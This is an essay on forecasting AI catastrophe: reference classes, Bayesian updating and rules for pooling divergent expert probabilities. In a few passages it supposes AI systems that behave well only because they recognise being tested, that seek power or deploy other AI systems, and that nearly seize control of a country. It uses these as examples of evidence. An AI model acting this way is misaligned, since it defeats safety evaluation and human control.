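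The forecast falls because the person in isolation never hears what AI systems can do. Heavy investment counts because it adds trials, but the method treats a system that falls just short of AGI as a failure, the same as one that can barely play draughts. Davidson acknowledges that the method leaves out how close the field is to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence, and offers the result only as a starting point. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By the end of 2026, the omitted evidence mostly suggests that those forecasts are too low.

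Under Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 2.6% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37. Suppose someone in 2020 thought AI had a 40% chance of becoming as capable as it was in 2026 by that year if AGI was coming by 2036, but only a 1% chance if it was not. For that person, the progress since 2020 has a likelihood ratio of 40, which is enough. Others will choose different percentages, but a ratio this large is plausible, so recent evidence could reasonably override a prior based on 70 years of failure.

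This would not settle the disagreement between the concerned and skeptical groups, because they already agreed about the arrival of powerful AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and people use other reference classes to judge that.

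### Growth, earlier technologies and other species

The history of economic growth can support two opposite priors. Income per person in the United States has risen steadily for about 150 years, through electricity, cars and computers, and someone who looks only at this period will expect AI to continue the trend. Over a longer period, growth has sped up enormously. To test how much the starting date matters, Davidson weights each year by the growth of the world economy. The nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count for only about 220 years at the average rate since 1956, which means average growth was more than thirty times slower before 1956 than after it. Someone who starts from this longer record will find it easier to believe that AI could speed up growth again.

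Even the AGI forecast depends on how one treats this history. Someone might argue that the count of failures should start in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since then. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, that earlier start would lower Davidson's 2021 forecast for AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. Weighting the years by economic growth brings it back to 2.7%, because most of the early years then hardly count.

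The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as an ordinary technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products through society. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is a product. Some people already create simple apps with such tools, while larger changes to how people use software come later. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, so a model's test scores do not show whether the products built on it are useful.

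Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) compares this idea of AI to electricity and quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as "akin to a separate species". If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, people will have decades to notice and correct problems. The skeptical group assumes this kind of slow change.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a good objection, because the slow spread of electricity is evidence about how fast people adopt new things, and a reason to doubt forecasts of sudden upheaval, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control AI systems once they were everywhere. Electricity never pursued goals of its own. Humanity has also survived every past technology,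 so a forecaster who puts AI in that class will start with a prior for extinction near zero before considering anything specific to AI.

The concerned group preferred the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Rosenberg and colleagues report that its members had in mind cases such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. If the pattern holds, humanity will be in serious danger once AI far surpasses it. The comparison is relevant because it concerns what a more capable agent does to a less capable one. But many less capable species have survived alongside humans, and the animals that died out had no influence over what humans wanted, whereas people may have some over what AI wants. The same reference class could support a high prior or a fairly modest one, depending on which animals one counts and how much weight one gives to this difference.

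### When shared evidence brings priors together

Davidson's model gives a simple example of priors converging. In 1956, someone using Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 1 in 2 chance of arriving in the first year, 150 times the chance given by someone who started at 1 in 300. After 70 years without AGI, their estimates for the next year are 1 in 72 and 1 in 370, which differ by a factor of about 5. After a thousand years without AGI, they would differ by a factor of only 1.3.

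Savage claimed in 1954 that people who update by Bayes' rule will eventually learn the truth, and so agree, if they give the truth some probability at the start and the evidence is informative. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarises his claim this way.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains a result that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Two people watch the same endless series of observations, and each starts with a probability for everything the series might contain. Their probabilities may differ, but neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Both are then certain from the beginning that, as they see more observations, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the series will eventually shrink to zero.

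QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%, although neither rules out any bias strictly between 0 and 1. After 600 flips, their probabilities for heads on the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. But their largest disagreement about the whole future series, which began at 0.99, is still 0.23. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 of them. (Strictly speaking, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover a coin with a single fixed bias, but another theorem gives the same result.)

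The condition about zero probabilities is essential. If one person were certain that the coin landed heads exactly 40% of the time and the other were certain of exactly 60%, no number of flips would change either mind. The concerned and skeptical groups don't have this problem, because 0.12% is small but not zero. Their difficulty is that a catastrophe happens at most once. They can watch other things, such as AI systems' test results and accidents, but Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies only that they would eventually agree about future results and accidents. Whether they would also agree about the danger depends on what they think those observations mean.

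### When people disagree about what the evidence means

Acemoglu and colleagues study this problem with two people who want to know whether the world is in state A or state B. Both see an endless series of public signals, each pointing to one of the two states. If they know how reliable the signals are, they will learn the true state and agree. But suppose, in one version, that each is slightly unsure how reliable they are. The first person gives state A a probability of 1/3 and is almost certain that signals are right about 70% of the time. The second gives A a probability of 2/3 and is almost certain that signals are right about 80% of the time. Each leaves a tiny probability that the signals are worthless and could point to A with any frequency.

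Suppose 70% of the signals point to A. The first person expected this if A is true, and so becomes nearly certain of A. The second expected 80% if A is true and 20% if B is, and so concludes that the signals are worthless and stays at 2/3. If 80% of the signals had pointed to A, the second person would have become nearly certain of A and the first would have stayed at 1/3. If the frequency had matched neither person's expectations, both would have kept their priors. In every case they end up at least about 1/3 apart, although they have seen the same evidence and made no mistakes. Both expect this disagreement beforehand, and each believes that they will learn the truth and the other person won't.

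The gap in this example remains even if the two people expect almost the same reliability, such as 70% and 70.1%, provided that each is confident enough in their own figure. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in any model of this kind, some arbitrarily small doubts about the evidence can produce lasting disagreement, though not all do. In their main example, agreement survives when people consider large errors in their assumptions extremely improbable, as under a normal distribution, but can fail when large errors are only moderately improbable, as under the Pareto distribution often used for incomes. People's beliefs can also stay close for a long time before moving apart.

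This behaviour is less strange than it may seem. In an example from the same paper, nuclear residue at three sites in a country looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would make people suspect their instruments.

Something similar could happen with AI if new systems keep passing their safety tests. One forecaster might count each pass as evidence that AI is safe. Another might suspect that the systems behave well because they recognise when they are being tested, and a perfect record might even strengthen this suspicion. The forecasters could agree on how many tests the next system will pass and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. In 2023, the concerned group also gave more weight than the other group to theoretical arguments with several steps.

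### What could supply a likelihood ratio of 208?

Moving a forecast of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20% means raising the odds from 0.0012014 to 0.25, which requires the likelihood ratio of about 208 mentioned earlier. Even if the evidence were certain to appear when a catastrophe is coming, it would need to have less than a 0.5% chance of appearing when none is coming. Someone at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 0.6% chance to ever seeing evidence that would take them to 20%. If they think such evidence is more likely than that, their forecast should already be above 0.12%.

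The arrival of powerful AI by 2100 would barely change the skeptics' forecast of catastrophe, because they already gave it a 90% chance. Even if a catastrophe could not happen without powerful AI, learning that it will arrive by then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, which would raise their forecast from 0.12% to 0.13%. An arrival much earlier than the skeptics expected would count for more. Still, the groups found that progress in many AI capabilities was only a weak crux, meaning that learning about it would change their forecasts only slightly.

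More direct signs of danger would be stronger evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how informative the best questions were with a skeptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if some event happened by 2030. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, so reaching a ratio of 208 would take at least five such events. Their ratios can be multiplied only if the events are independent, both in worlds that are heading for catastrophe and in worlds that are not. That is unlikely for AI. For example, if evaluators found that a system sought power, they would be more likely to find that it could also develop and deploy other AI systems by itself, so the second finding would add less than the first.

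Even a dramatic event, such as an AI system's nearly successful attempt to seize control of a country, might not provide a likelihood ratio of 208. If half of all worlds heading for catastrophe would see such an attempt first, it would have to happen in no more than about 1 in 416 of the other worlds to reach that ratio. A skeptic could easily think it more common than that, because a failed attempt might frighten governments into taking precautions that prevent the catastrophe. The failure would also show that people had managed to stop an AI at least once.

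Moving a concerned forecaster from 20% to 0.12% takes equally strong evidence in the opposite direction. Such evidence is much easier to expect, because the concerned forecaster already thinks catastrophe probably won't happen and can assign up to an 80% chance to eventually being reassured. Several decades of living safely with AI far more capable than people might be enough, but by then governments would already have made most of the decisions they wanted the forecast for.

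## What does each way of averaging probabilities assume about priors?

Governments may have to act before evidence about AI brings the concerned and skeptical groups into agreement. An official who wants a single figure must then combine differing forecasts, usually with a pooling rule, a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one. Most of the literature concerns three such rules. For forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the simplest versions of these rules give results from 0.03% to 10%, and much of the spread comes from how the rules treat priors.

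### Three formulas

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. If n people give an event the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the pooled probability is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where no weight w is negative and the weights add up to one. With equal weights, 20% and 0.12% give about 10.1%.

The geometric pool multiplies probabilities and uses the weights as exponents. For each outcome x on a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes,

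P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ,

where c is the number that makes the results add up to one. A comment on the forum post *Aggregating forecasts* shows why this rescaling is necessary. Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. The geometric mean of these is 89.0%, while the geometric mean of their probabilities for no rain is 4.5%, which leaves 6.5% unaccounted for. After rescaling, the chance of rain is 95.2%. On a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging log-odds. The two groups' odds of catastrophe are 0.25 and 0.0012, the square root of their product is 0.0173, and the pooled probability is 1.7%.

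The multiplicative pool takes the full product of everyone's probabilities, together with a correcting factor P₀:

P(x) = c × P₀(x) × P₁(x) × P₂(x) × … × Pₙ(x).

In the simplest version, P₀ is the same for every outcome and has no effect. The groups' odds then multiply to 0.0003, a probability of 0.03%, which is lower than either group's forecast.

This would be the right answer if both groups had started at 50% and then seen independent evidence. From a prior of 50%, the concerned group's evidence would have to favour safety by 4 to 1 and the skeptical group's by 832 to 1, which makes about 3,300 to 1 together. If the groups shared some other prior, each forecast already contains it, so multiplying the forecasts counts it twice. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the correction for two people, which divides by the prior odds once:

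pooled odds = first person's odds × second person's odds ÷ prior odds.

With a shared prior of 1%, the result is 2.9%, the same figure as in the earlier example of forecasters who pooled independent evidence. Other priors give very different results:

| Prior that both groups shared | Multiplicative pool of 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.12% | 20% |
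| 0.1% | 23% |

With the forecasts held fixed, a lower shared prior gives a higher combined result, because the evidence that took the concerned group to 20% must have been stronger. If the shared prior was 0.12%, the same as the skeptical group's forecast, then that group has learned nothing either way, and the combined result is the concerned group's 20%.

The prior matters even when people agree, as with the climate panel described earlier. In the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If both started with a prior of 50%, the combined probability should be 10%, but if both started with a prior of 10%, it should be 50%.

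### When each formula is right

Tammet and colleagues look for situations in which each rule gives exactly the correct probability. The linear pool is correct when one of several alternatives applies and you don't know which. For example, a question about "Cambridge" may refer to the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. Similarly, 10.1% would be correct if exactly one of the two groups had the right forecast, given everything anyone knows, and you considered each group equally likely to have it. The groups' priors can then differ by any amount, but you need a probability that each group is right.

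It is harder to find a situation in which the geometric pool is the right method. On a yes-or-no question, it is right if, for example, both people started at 50%, had independent evidence, and stated log-odds twice as large as their evidence justified. For the two groups in the 2023 debate, the justified forecasts would then have been 33% and 3.4%, and multiplying their odds gives 1.7%. These conditions are unlikely to have all held in that debate.

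Pettigrew and Weisberg give a more natural example in *Geometric Pooling*. Two people share a prior about a coin's bias, its long-run chance of heads, and consider every bias equally likely. One then sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they pool their probabilities for the possible biases geometrically, the result matches the beliefs of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 flips. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 flips, so the pool is centred in the right place but is more spread out than it should be. The linear pool does worse because it has peaks near 70% and 30%, although the combined flips suggest a fair coin.

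If the two people have different priors, geometric pooling is equivalent to pooling those priors geometrically and then updating on the average of the two sets of flips. So the rule doesn't need a shared prior, but everyone's prior affects the result. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that you may not want this. If you value another person's opinion only for the data behind it, you would have to remove their prior before pooling.

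Their example also shows that the choice between the rules can depend on what people report. Suppose the two people state only their probabilities for heads on the next flip. The linear pool of those probabilities is 50%, the same figure implied by the geometric pool of their beliefs about the bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that this equality holds for a wide range of shared priors when both people have seen the same number of flips.

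Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling* derives the geometric pool from a common prior under restrictive conditions. Suppose two people share a prior over the four possible results of two coin tosses. One sees that the first toss was heads, and the other sees that the second was tails. If they report a probability for each of the four results, the geometric pool gives 100% to heads followed by tails, which is correct. The linear pool can leave most of the probability on results that one of them has ruled out. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that people who report in such detail have in effect revealed their evidence, and could more easily just state it. They also note that another rule, based on harmonic means, passes the same test. A bare forecast of 20% for catastrophe reveals almost nothing about the evidence behind it, so this argument gives little support to 1.7%.

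### Pooling one event at a time

Much of the literature judges pooling rules by the axioms they satisfy rather than by the situations they suit. Unanimity preservation requires that if everyone has the same probabilities for everything, the pool has them too. Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on people's probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List connect the second requirement to the democratic idea that a group's view on an issue should come from its members' views on that issue.

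Eventwise independence is equivalent to marginalisation, which requires that the pooled probability of an event stay the same when someone adds other events to the list or removes them. This prevents whoever sets the questions from manipulating the panel's forecast for snow by also asking about hail.

If there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence. János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved this in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981. The main idea is easiest to see if we assume that one function D turns people's probabilities for any event into the pooled probability. If x stands for everyone's probabilities of extinction and y for their probabilities of some other catastrophe, the pooled probability of either happening is D(x + y). Since the two exclude each other, it must also be D(x) + D(y). A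 function that always adds in this way and stays between 0 and 1 has to be a weighted sum. Unanimity preservation then makes the weights add up to one.

A panel that forecasts only whether AI will cause a catastrophe can use either the linear or the geometric pool without violating these two axioms, because the only probabilities to add are those of an event and its opposite. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, study panels that consider only some events and leave out artificial combinations such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". They find that many such lists of events also permit rules that are not linear.

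The difference appears once the panel distinguishes kinds of catastrophe:

| | Extinction | Other catastrophe | Neither | Total catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Second person | 1% | 19% | 80% | 20% |
| Linear pool | 5.5% | 14.5% | 80% | 20% |
| Geometric pool | 3.3% | 14.2% | 82.5% | 17.5% |

Both people put the total risk at 20%, yet the geometric pool puts it at 17.5%. Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar example in *Opinion Pooling*, with heavy rain, light rain and no rain. They explain that a geometric pool preserves people's probabilities when they agree about everything, but may not preserve a probability they share for a single event.

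Under geometric pooling, dividing an event into parts lowers its pooled probability whenever people disagree about how to split its probability among those parts. The same people, with the same beliefs, could therefore report a lower risk of catastrophe if their panel listed ten kinds of catastrophe and one safe future than if it listed one kind of catastrophe and ten safe futures. The principle of indifference also gives results that depend on how the outcomes are divided.

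You could avoid this by averaging log-odds for each question separately, but then the answers need not add up to 100%. In the table's example they are 3.2%, 13.9% and 80%, which total 97.1%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats this as a decisive objection. One commenter suggests rescaling the figures, but the post's author replies that the forecast for one outcome would then rise predictably whenever someone also asked about the others separately. The objection is sound and counts against using log-odds when a panel's forecasts have to be consistent with each other, but it matters less for a single yes-or-no question.

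People's own probabilities also often fail to add up, so an aggregator may have to repair them before or after pooling. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) compares two repairs. One makes the smallest change in squared distance by adding the same amount to every probability on the list. It gives the same result before or after linear pooling, but not always with geometric pooling. The other minimises a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It gives the same result before or after geometric pooling, but not always with linear pooling. Each pooling rule has its own natural measure of distance, so using distance to argue for one rule mostly moves the dispute to which measure to choose.

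### Pooling before or after the news

External Bayesianity, which Albert Madansky proposed in 1964, concerns evidence that everyone sees and interprets in the same way. Pooling people's forecasts and then updating the pool should give the same result as updating each forecast and then pooling. Suppose both groups learn something ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not:

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
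|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.8% | 36.3% |
| Geometric | 14.8% | 14.8% |

The linear pool of 10.1% corresponds to odds of 0.112, which the evidence raises to 1.12, or a probability of 52.8%. If the groups update first, the concerned group moves to 71.4% and the skeptical group to 1.2%, which average 36.3%. The geometric pool gives the same result in either order because shared evidence changes each group's log-odds by the same amount, and so changes their average by that amount too.

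Dietrich and List worry that under a rule that fails this test, someone could manipulate the group by choosing when to release information. In this example, a person who wanted a high forecast from a linear pool would hold back the alarming news until the group had pooled its opinions.

Geometric pooling rules satisfy external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation, but so do other rules. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, shows that under certain regularity conditions, only geometric rules are externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, describe all externally Bayesian rules and the conditions under which these rules reduce to a geometric average. In Dietrich and List's view, the extra conditions are technical and not compelling on their own, so the case for geometric pooling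 is less complete than the case for linear pooling.

Elkin and Pettigrew point out that no rule satisfies unanimity preservation, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity unless one person's opinion always prevails. Only linear pools satisfy the first two axioms, and Madansky proved that a linear pool is guaranteed to satisfy the third only if one person has all the weight. Otherwise, pooling before updating gives the same result as updating before pooling only in special cases, such as when people agree on how probable the new evidence was.

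There is also good reason to doubt external Bayesianity when priors differ. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horse racing. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read that she won. It seems reasonable to give Daniel's opinions more weight from then on, including about today's race, but a geometric pool with fixed weights would keep the weights the same.

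Yang's *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) gives a similar example. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these later opinions might well trust both equally. But someone who knew their priors would trust Bob more, because Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely.

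In 1968, Howard Raiffa worked out how to adjust the weights in a linear pool so that pooling before or after updating gives the same result. Each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave the evidence. In the AI example, the concerned group gave the evidence about 2.8 times the probability that the skeptical group did, so its weight rises from 50% to 73%. The weighted average of 71.4% and 1.2% is then 52.8%, the same as when the groups pool first. If the weights represent how likely each group is to be right, 52.8% is the correct answer, and 36.3% comes from failing to adjust them.

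Yang therefore requires the two orders to agree only when people already gave the same probability to every outcome that the news rules out. In that case they also gave the news itself the same probability, so it cannot make anyone look more credible. This weaker axiom, with some standard assumptions about rational choice, leads to linear pooling. The full axiom, combined with Yang's other assumptions, would let one expert decide everything. One of those assumptions is that a group should be indifferent between two options if all its members are. The geometric pool violates it, because two people could each value a $100 ticket on catastrophe at $20 while their group values it at $17.50.

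These arguments weaken the objection to linear pooling, but to apply Raiffa's formula, an aggregator must know how probable each person considered the news. Someone given only the figures 71.4% and 1.2% would not know that the weights should have changed.

### Evidence that only one person has

External Bayesianity makes little sense for evidence that people have not shared. Dietrich and List replace it with individualwise Bayesianity, which requires that evidence have the same effect whether one person updates on it before pooling or the whole group updates on it afterwards. The geometric pool does not meet this requirement. If the skeptical group alone finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 and reports only its new forecast of 1.2%, the geometric pool rises from 1.7% to 5.2%. Pooling first and then updating on the same evidence would give 14.8%.

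Dietrich and List prove that the multiplicative pools are the only rules that satisfy the axiom, as long as nobody gives any outcome a probability of zero. Their proof starts with everyone giving every outcome the same probability, then treats each person's actual opinion as evidence that moves them from this starting point. By the axiom, each piece of evidence must multiply the pooled probabilities, so once everyone has updated, the pool is the product of all their opinions and the factor P₀.

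Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, give another argument for multiplying. If you revise your opinion after hearing from one peer at a time, and adjust your other beliefs to match, multiplication is the only standard rule under which the order of the conversations doesn't affect the result. With simple averages, someone who starts at 5% and averages their estimate with the concerned group's, then averages the result with the skeptical group's, ends up at 6.3%. In the reverse order, they end up at 11.3%.

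But multiplication badly exaggerates evidence that people share. With a prior of 1%, the two groups' multiplicative pool is 2.9%. One new piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 should raise it to 23%. If both groups update on that evidence before pooling, the rule counts it twice and gives 75%. (Elkin and Pettigrew say that multiplicative rules do satisfy external Bayesianity, but they consider only evidence that rules out some of the listed outcomes, and ruling out an outcome twice has no further effect.)

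Multiplying also makes the result very sensitive to the prior. For n people with a shared prior, Dietrich and List show that the correcting factor has to cancel all but one of the n copies of that prior. In a panel of ten, that means dividing by the prior odds nine times. If the real prior was 1% and the aggregator assumed 2%, the pooled odds would be too low by a factor of about 560. Dietrich and List also give a version for people with different priors, but the aggregator then has to know each person's prior.

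### Which rule fits the AI forecasts?

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling may be a fair procedure but has no epistemic justification. On epistemic grounds, they favour geometric pooling when people have the same information and multiplicative pooling when their information is private, apart from a common background. They say mixtures of the two cases need a more complicated rule.

Multiplication is inappropriate when forecasters share evidence. The concerned and skeptical groups spent eight weeks exchanging arguments, so treating their forecasts as independent evidence would count much of the same material twice. This favors the geometric pool, which gives 1.7%.

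Their case for preferring it to the linear pool is weaker. It rests largely on external Bayesianity, which is least convincing when people's priors differ, and different priors are one of the main reasons people with the same information disagree. Tammet and colleagues' result also shows that there can be epistemic reasons to use a linear pool. If you think one group has roughly the right model of AI risk and the other does not, averaging the probabilities is the correct calculation.

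When two people have the same evidence and agree on its strength, the geometric pool of their forecasts is the forecast they would reach by agreeing on a compromise prior, halfway between theirs in log-odds, and then updating it on that evidence. This is a coherent way to settle a disagreement about priors, but the axioms don't imply that the midpoint is more accurate than either person's prior.

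### Mean, median or average log-odds?

People who run forecasting platforms and workshops face the same choice, usually for a single yes-or-no question. Many prefer the average of log-odds to the ordinary mean because the mean almost ignores very low forecasts, such as the one in a million considered earlier. If the skeptics had good reasons for such an extreme figure, the mean would lose important information.

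Averaging log-odds has also done well on questions with known answers. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, Satopää and colleagues found that a method based on average log-odds had a lower squared error than the mean or the median. Their method also extremises the result, pushing it away from 50% by multiplying the average log-odds by a number above one. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median and the average of log-odds do much better than the mean.

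Another commenter offers an explanation based on a simulation. In the simulation, a stream of information gradually reveals whether something will happen, and each expert has followed it up to a different, unknown point. Experts who have seen more tend to give forecasts closer to 0 or 1, so averaging log-odds helps because it gives extreme forecasts more influence.

In that simulation everyone starts at 50%, so a forecast near 0 or 1 suggests that the forecaster has information. This may not hold for unprecedented events. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a coin that will be flipped 20 times. One expert gives a particular sequence of heads and tails a probability of about one in a million, as anyone would for a fair coin, and another gives it 10%. The 10% forecast is the surprising one, because an expert would need special knowledge to make it. Likewise, 0.12% for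 AI catastrophe could be a forecaster's starting point for any new technology, while the concerned group's 20% could reflect everything that moved its forecast upward.

Two examples from the same discussion use identical numbers but favor different ways of averaging. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth person says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurd. In the second, the question is whether you will catch, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the virus behind COVID-19 contains it, and says 1 in 10. Here the mean is far closer to the truth than the median or the average of log-odds.

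Extremising assumes a 50% prior more directly. Multiplying the two groups' average log-odds by 1.5 lowers the forecast from 1.7% to 0.23%, and multiplying by 2 lowers it to 0.03%, the same result as the simple multiplicative pool. This can make sense if people started near 50% and each hold part of the evidence. If they started at 1%, extremising counts that prior more than once.

The median seems to avoid these problems. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, it preserves unanimity and satisfies external Bayesianity, because shared evidence leaves the forecasts in the same order. Dietrich and List note that a geometric pool's weights may depend on the forecasts as long as shared evidence doesn't change the weights, and the median in effect gives all the weight to the middle forecaster. No single forecaster can move the median far with an extreme forecast.

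With more than two outcomes, however, medians may not add up. Suppose three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to the other two. The median for every outcome is 25%, although one of them has to happen. And when a panel falls into two camps, the median depends almost entirely on which camp has more members:

| Panel | Mean | Average log-odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
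| Three people at 20%, two at 0.12% | 12.0% | 2.9% | 20% |
| Two people at 20%, three at 0.12% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.12% |

Replacing one person changes the median by a factor of 167, so whoever selects such a panel is in effect choosing whose prior counts. With only one forecast from each group, the median doesn't help because there is no middle forecast.

The choice of pool can matter for decisions about extinction, because people would act on that risk at probabilities well below 50%. A government that would intervene at 5% would do so under the linear pool but not under the geometric one. The choice would not matter for the many decisions that depend only on whether an event is more likely than not. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, the equally weighted linear and geometric pools and the simple multiplicative pool agree on that question.

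If the official wants a single figure from these two groups, the mean is easier to defend when the groups are seen as rival models, one of which is about right. The average of log-odds is easier to defend as a compromise between the groups' priors. Averaging log-odds has worked well on ordinary questions, but this is limited evidence here because forecasters had more information about those events.

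### Nothing in the axioms sets the weights

All the linear and geometric figures for the two groups so far use equal weights, but the axioms allow any weights that add up to one. The results vary widely:

| Weight on the concerned group | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

An aggregator can get any result from 0.12% to 20% out of either rule by choosing the weights. More advanced theorems restrict the weights but still leave the aggregator to choose the numbers. According to the Paris School of Economics' summary of Franz Dietrich's work on Bayesian groups, different versions of the theory require, for example, that the weights be non-zero or add up to one.

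The effect of equal weights depends on whether the pool averages probabilities or log-odds. With equal weights, the geometric pool gives 1.7% and the linear pool gives 10.1%. A linear pool would give 1.7% if the concerned group had only 8% of the weight, and a geometric pool would give 10.1% if that group had 85%. Someone who wants to treat the groups equally therefore still has to choose between the two scales.

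An aggregator also can't easily use different weights for different subjects, such as trusting one group more about what AI systems will be able to do and the other more about how societies respond to new technology. Dietrich and List show that if a linear pool's weights vary from event to event, the pooled probabilities may no longer add up as probabilities should.

The weights in a linear pool can represent the aggregator's own probabilities that each forecaster is right. Raiffa's formula is then Bayes' rule, and it raises the weight of whichever forecaster found the new evidence more probable. The initial weights are the aggregator's prior about the forecasters. In ordinary forecasting, a record of past accuracy could help set them. An official who has no such record and gives each group a weight of 50% is still judging how likely the skeptics are to be right, and the 10.1% figure depends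 on that judgment.

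## How can you learn from an expert whose prior you reject?

A weight applies to an expert's whole forecast, so an official can't use it to keep what the expert has learned while discarding the expert's prior. An official might think the concerned group knows a great deal about AI but started from far too high a prior, and that the skeptical group started from one that was too low. Instead of weighting the forecasts, that official could treat each one as evidence and use it to update their own prior.

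Statisticians call this supra-Bayesianism. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, trace it to Robert Winkler in 1968 and the decision analyst Peter Morris in 1974. The aggregator needs a prior for the claim, and also an opinion about how likely the expert would be to report a given number if the claim were true and if it were false. On hearing the forecast,

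new odds = aggregator's prior odds × (probability of this forecast if the claim is true ÷ probability of this forecast if it is false).

An aggregator can learn from an expert's forecast even if the expert isn't sensible. Suppose the aggregator thinks the concerned group would be three times as likely to say 20% if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not. Hearing 20% then triples the aggregator's odds of catastrophe. An aggregator who started at 1% moves to 2.9%, even if they consider 20% much too high. If the group would have said 20% either way, the aggregator learns nothing from the forecast.

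Baccelli and Stewart describe supra-Bayesianism as the standard ideal for learning from other people, but it is very demanding. Easwaran and colleagues point out that you would need opinions about every number anyone you meet might report. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, doubts that a group could use the method, since its members would first have to agree on these probabilities, which might be harder than agreeing on the original claim. In 1985, Genest and Schervish relaxed these demands by not requiring the aggregator to specify a complete prior at the outset.

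French and others have studied a simpler case, in which the aggregator adopts a better-informed expert's probability. This becomes awkward with two such experts. Dawid and colleagues proved in 1995 that if you plan to adopt either expert's forecast when you hear it alone, and the average when you hear both, you must be certain that the two forecasts will never differ (discussed in Pettigrew and Weisberg 2024, *Updating on the evidence of others*).

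To see why, suppose you have heard only the first expert, who says 20%. Your probability is now 20%, so you must expect the average of the two forecasts to be 20%, and therefore expect the second expert to say 20% on average. The same reasoning applies in reverse and for any forecast. If each forecast is always the best guess of the other, the expected squared gap between them is zero, so the two could never disagree. Averaging log-odds on a yes-or-no question has the same problem. If you would trust either the concerned or the skeptical group alone, you therefore need another way to combine their forecasts.

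### Taking the expert's prior out

The calculation is much easier if the aggregator knows the expert's prior. An expert who updates by Bayes' rule multiplies their prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so dividing the reported odds by the prior odds recovers that ratio. The aggregator can then apply it to their own prior without ever hearing what the evidence was. A second expert supplies another ratio, and the two multiply if the experts' evidence is independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. In logarithms,

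new log-odds = aggregator's prior log-odds + the sum, over all experts, of (reported log-odds − that expert's prior log-odds).

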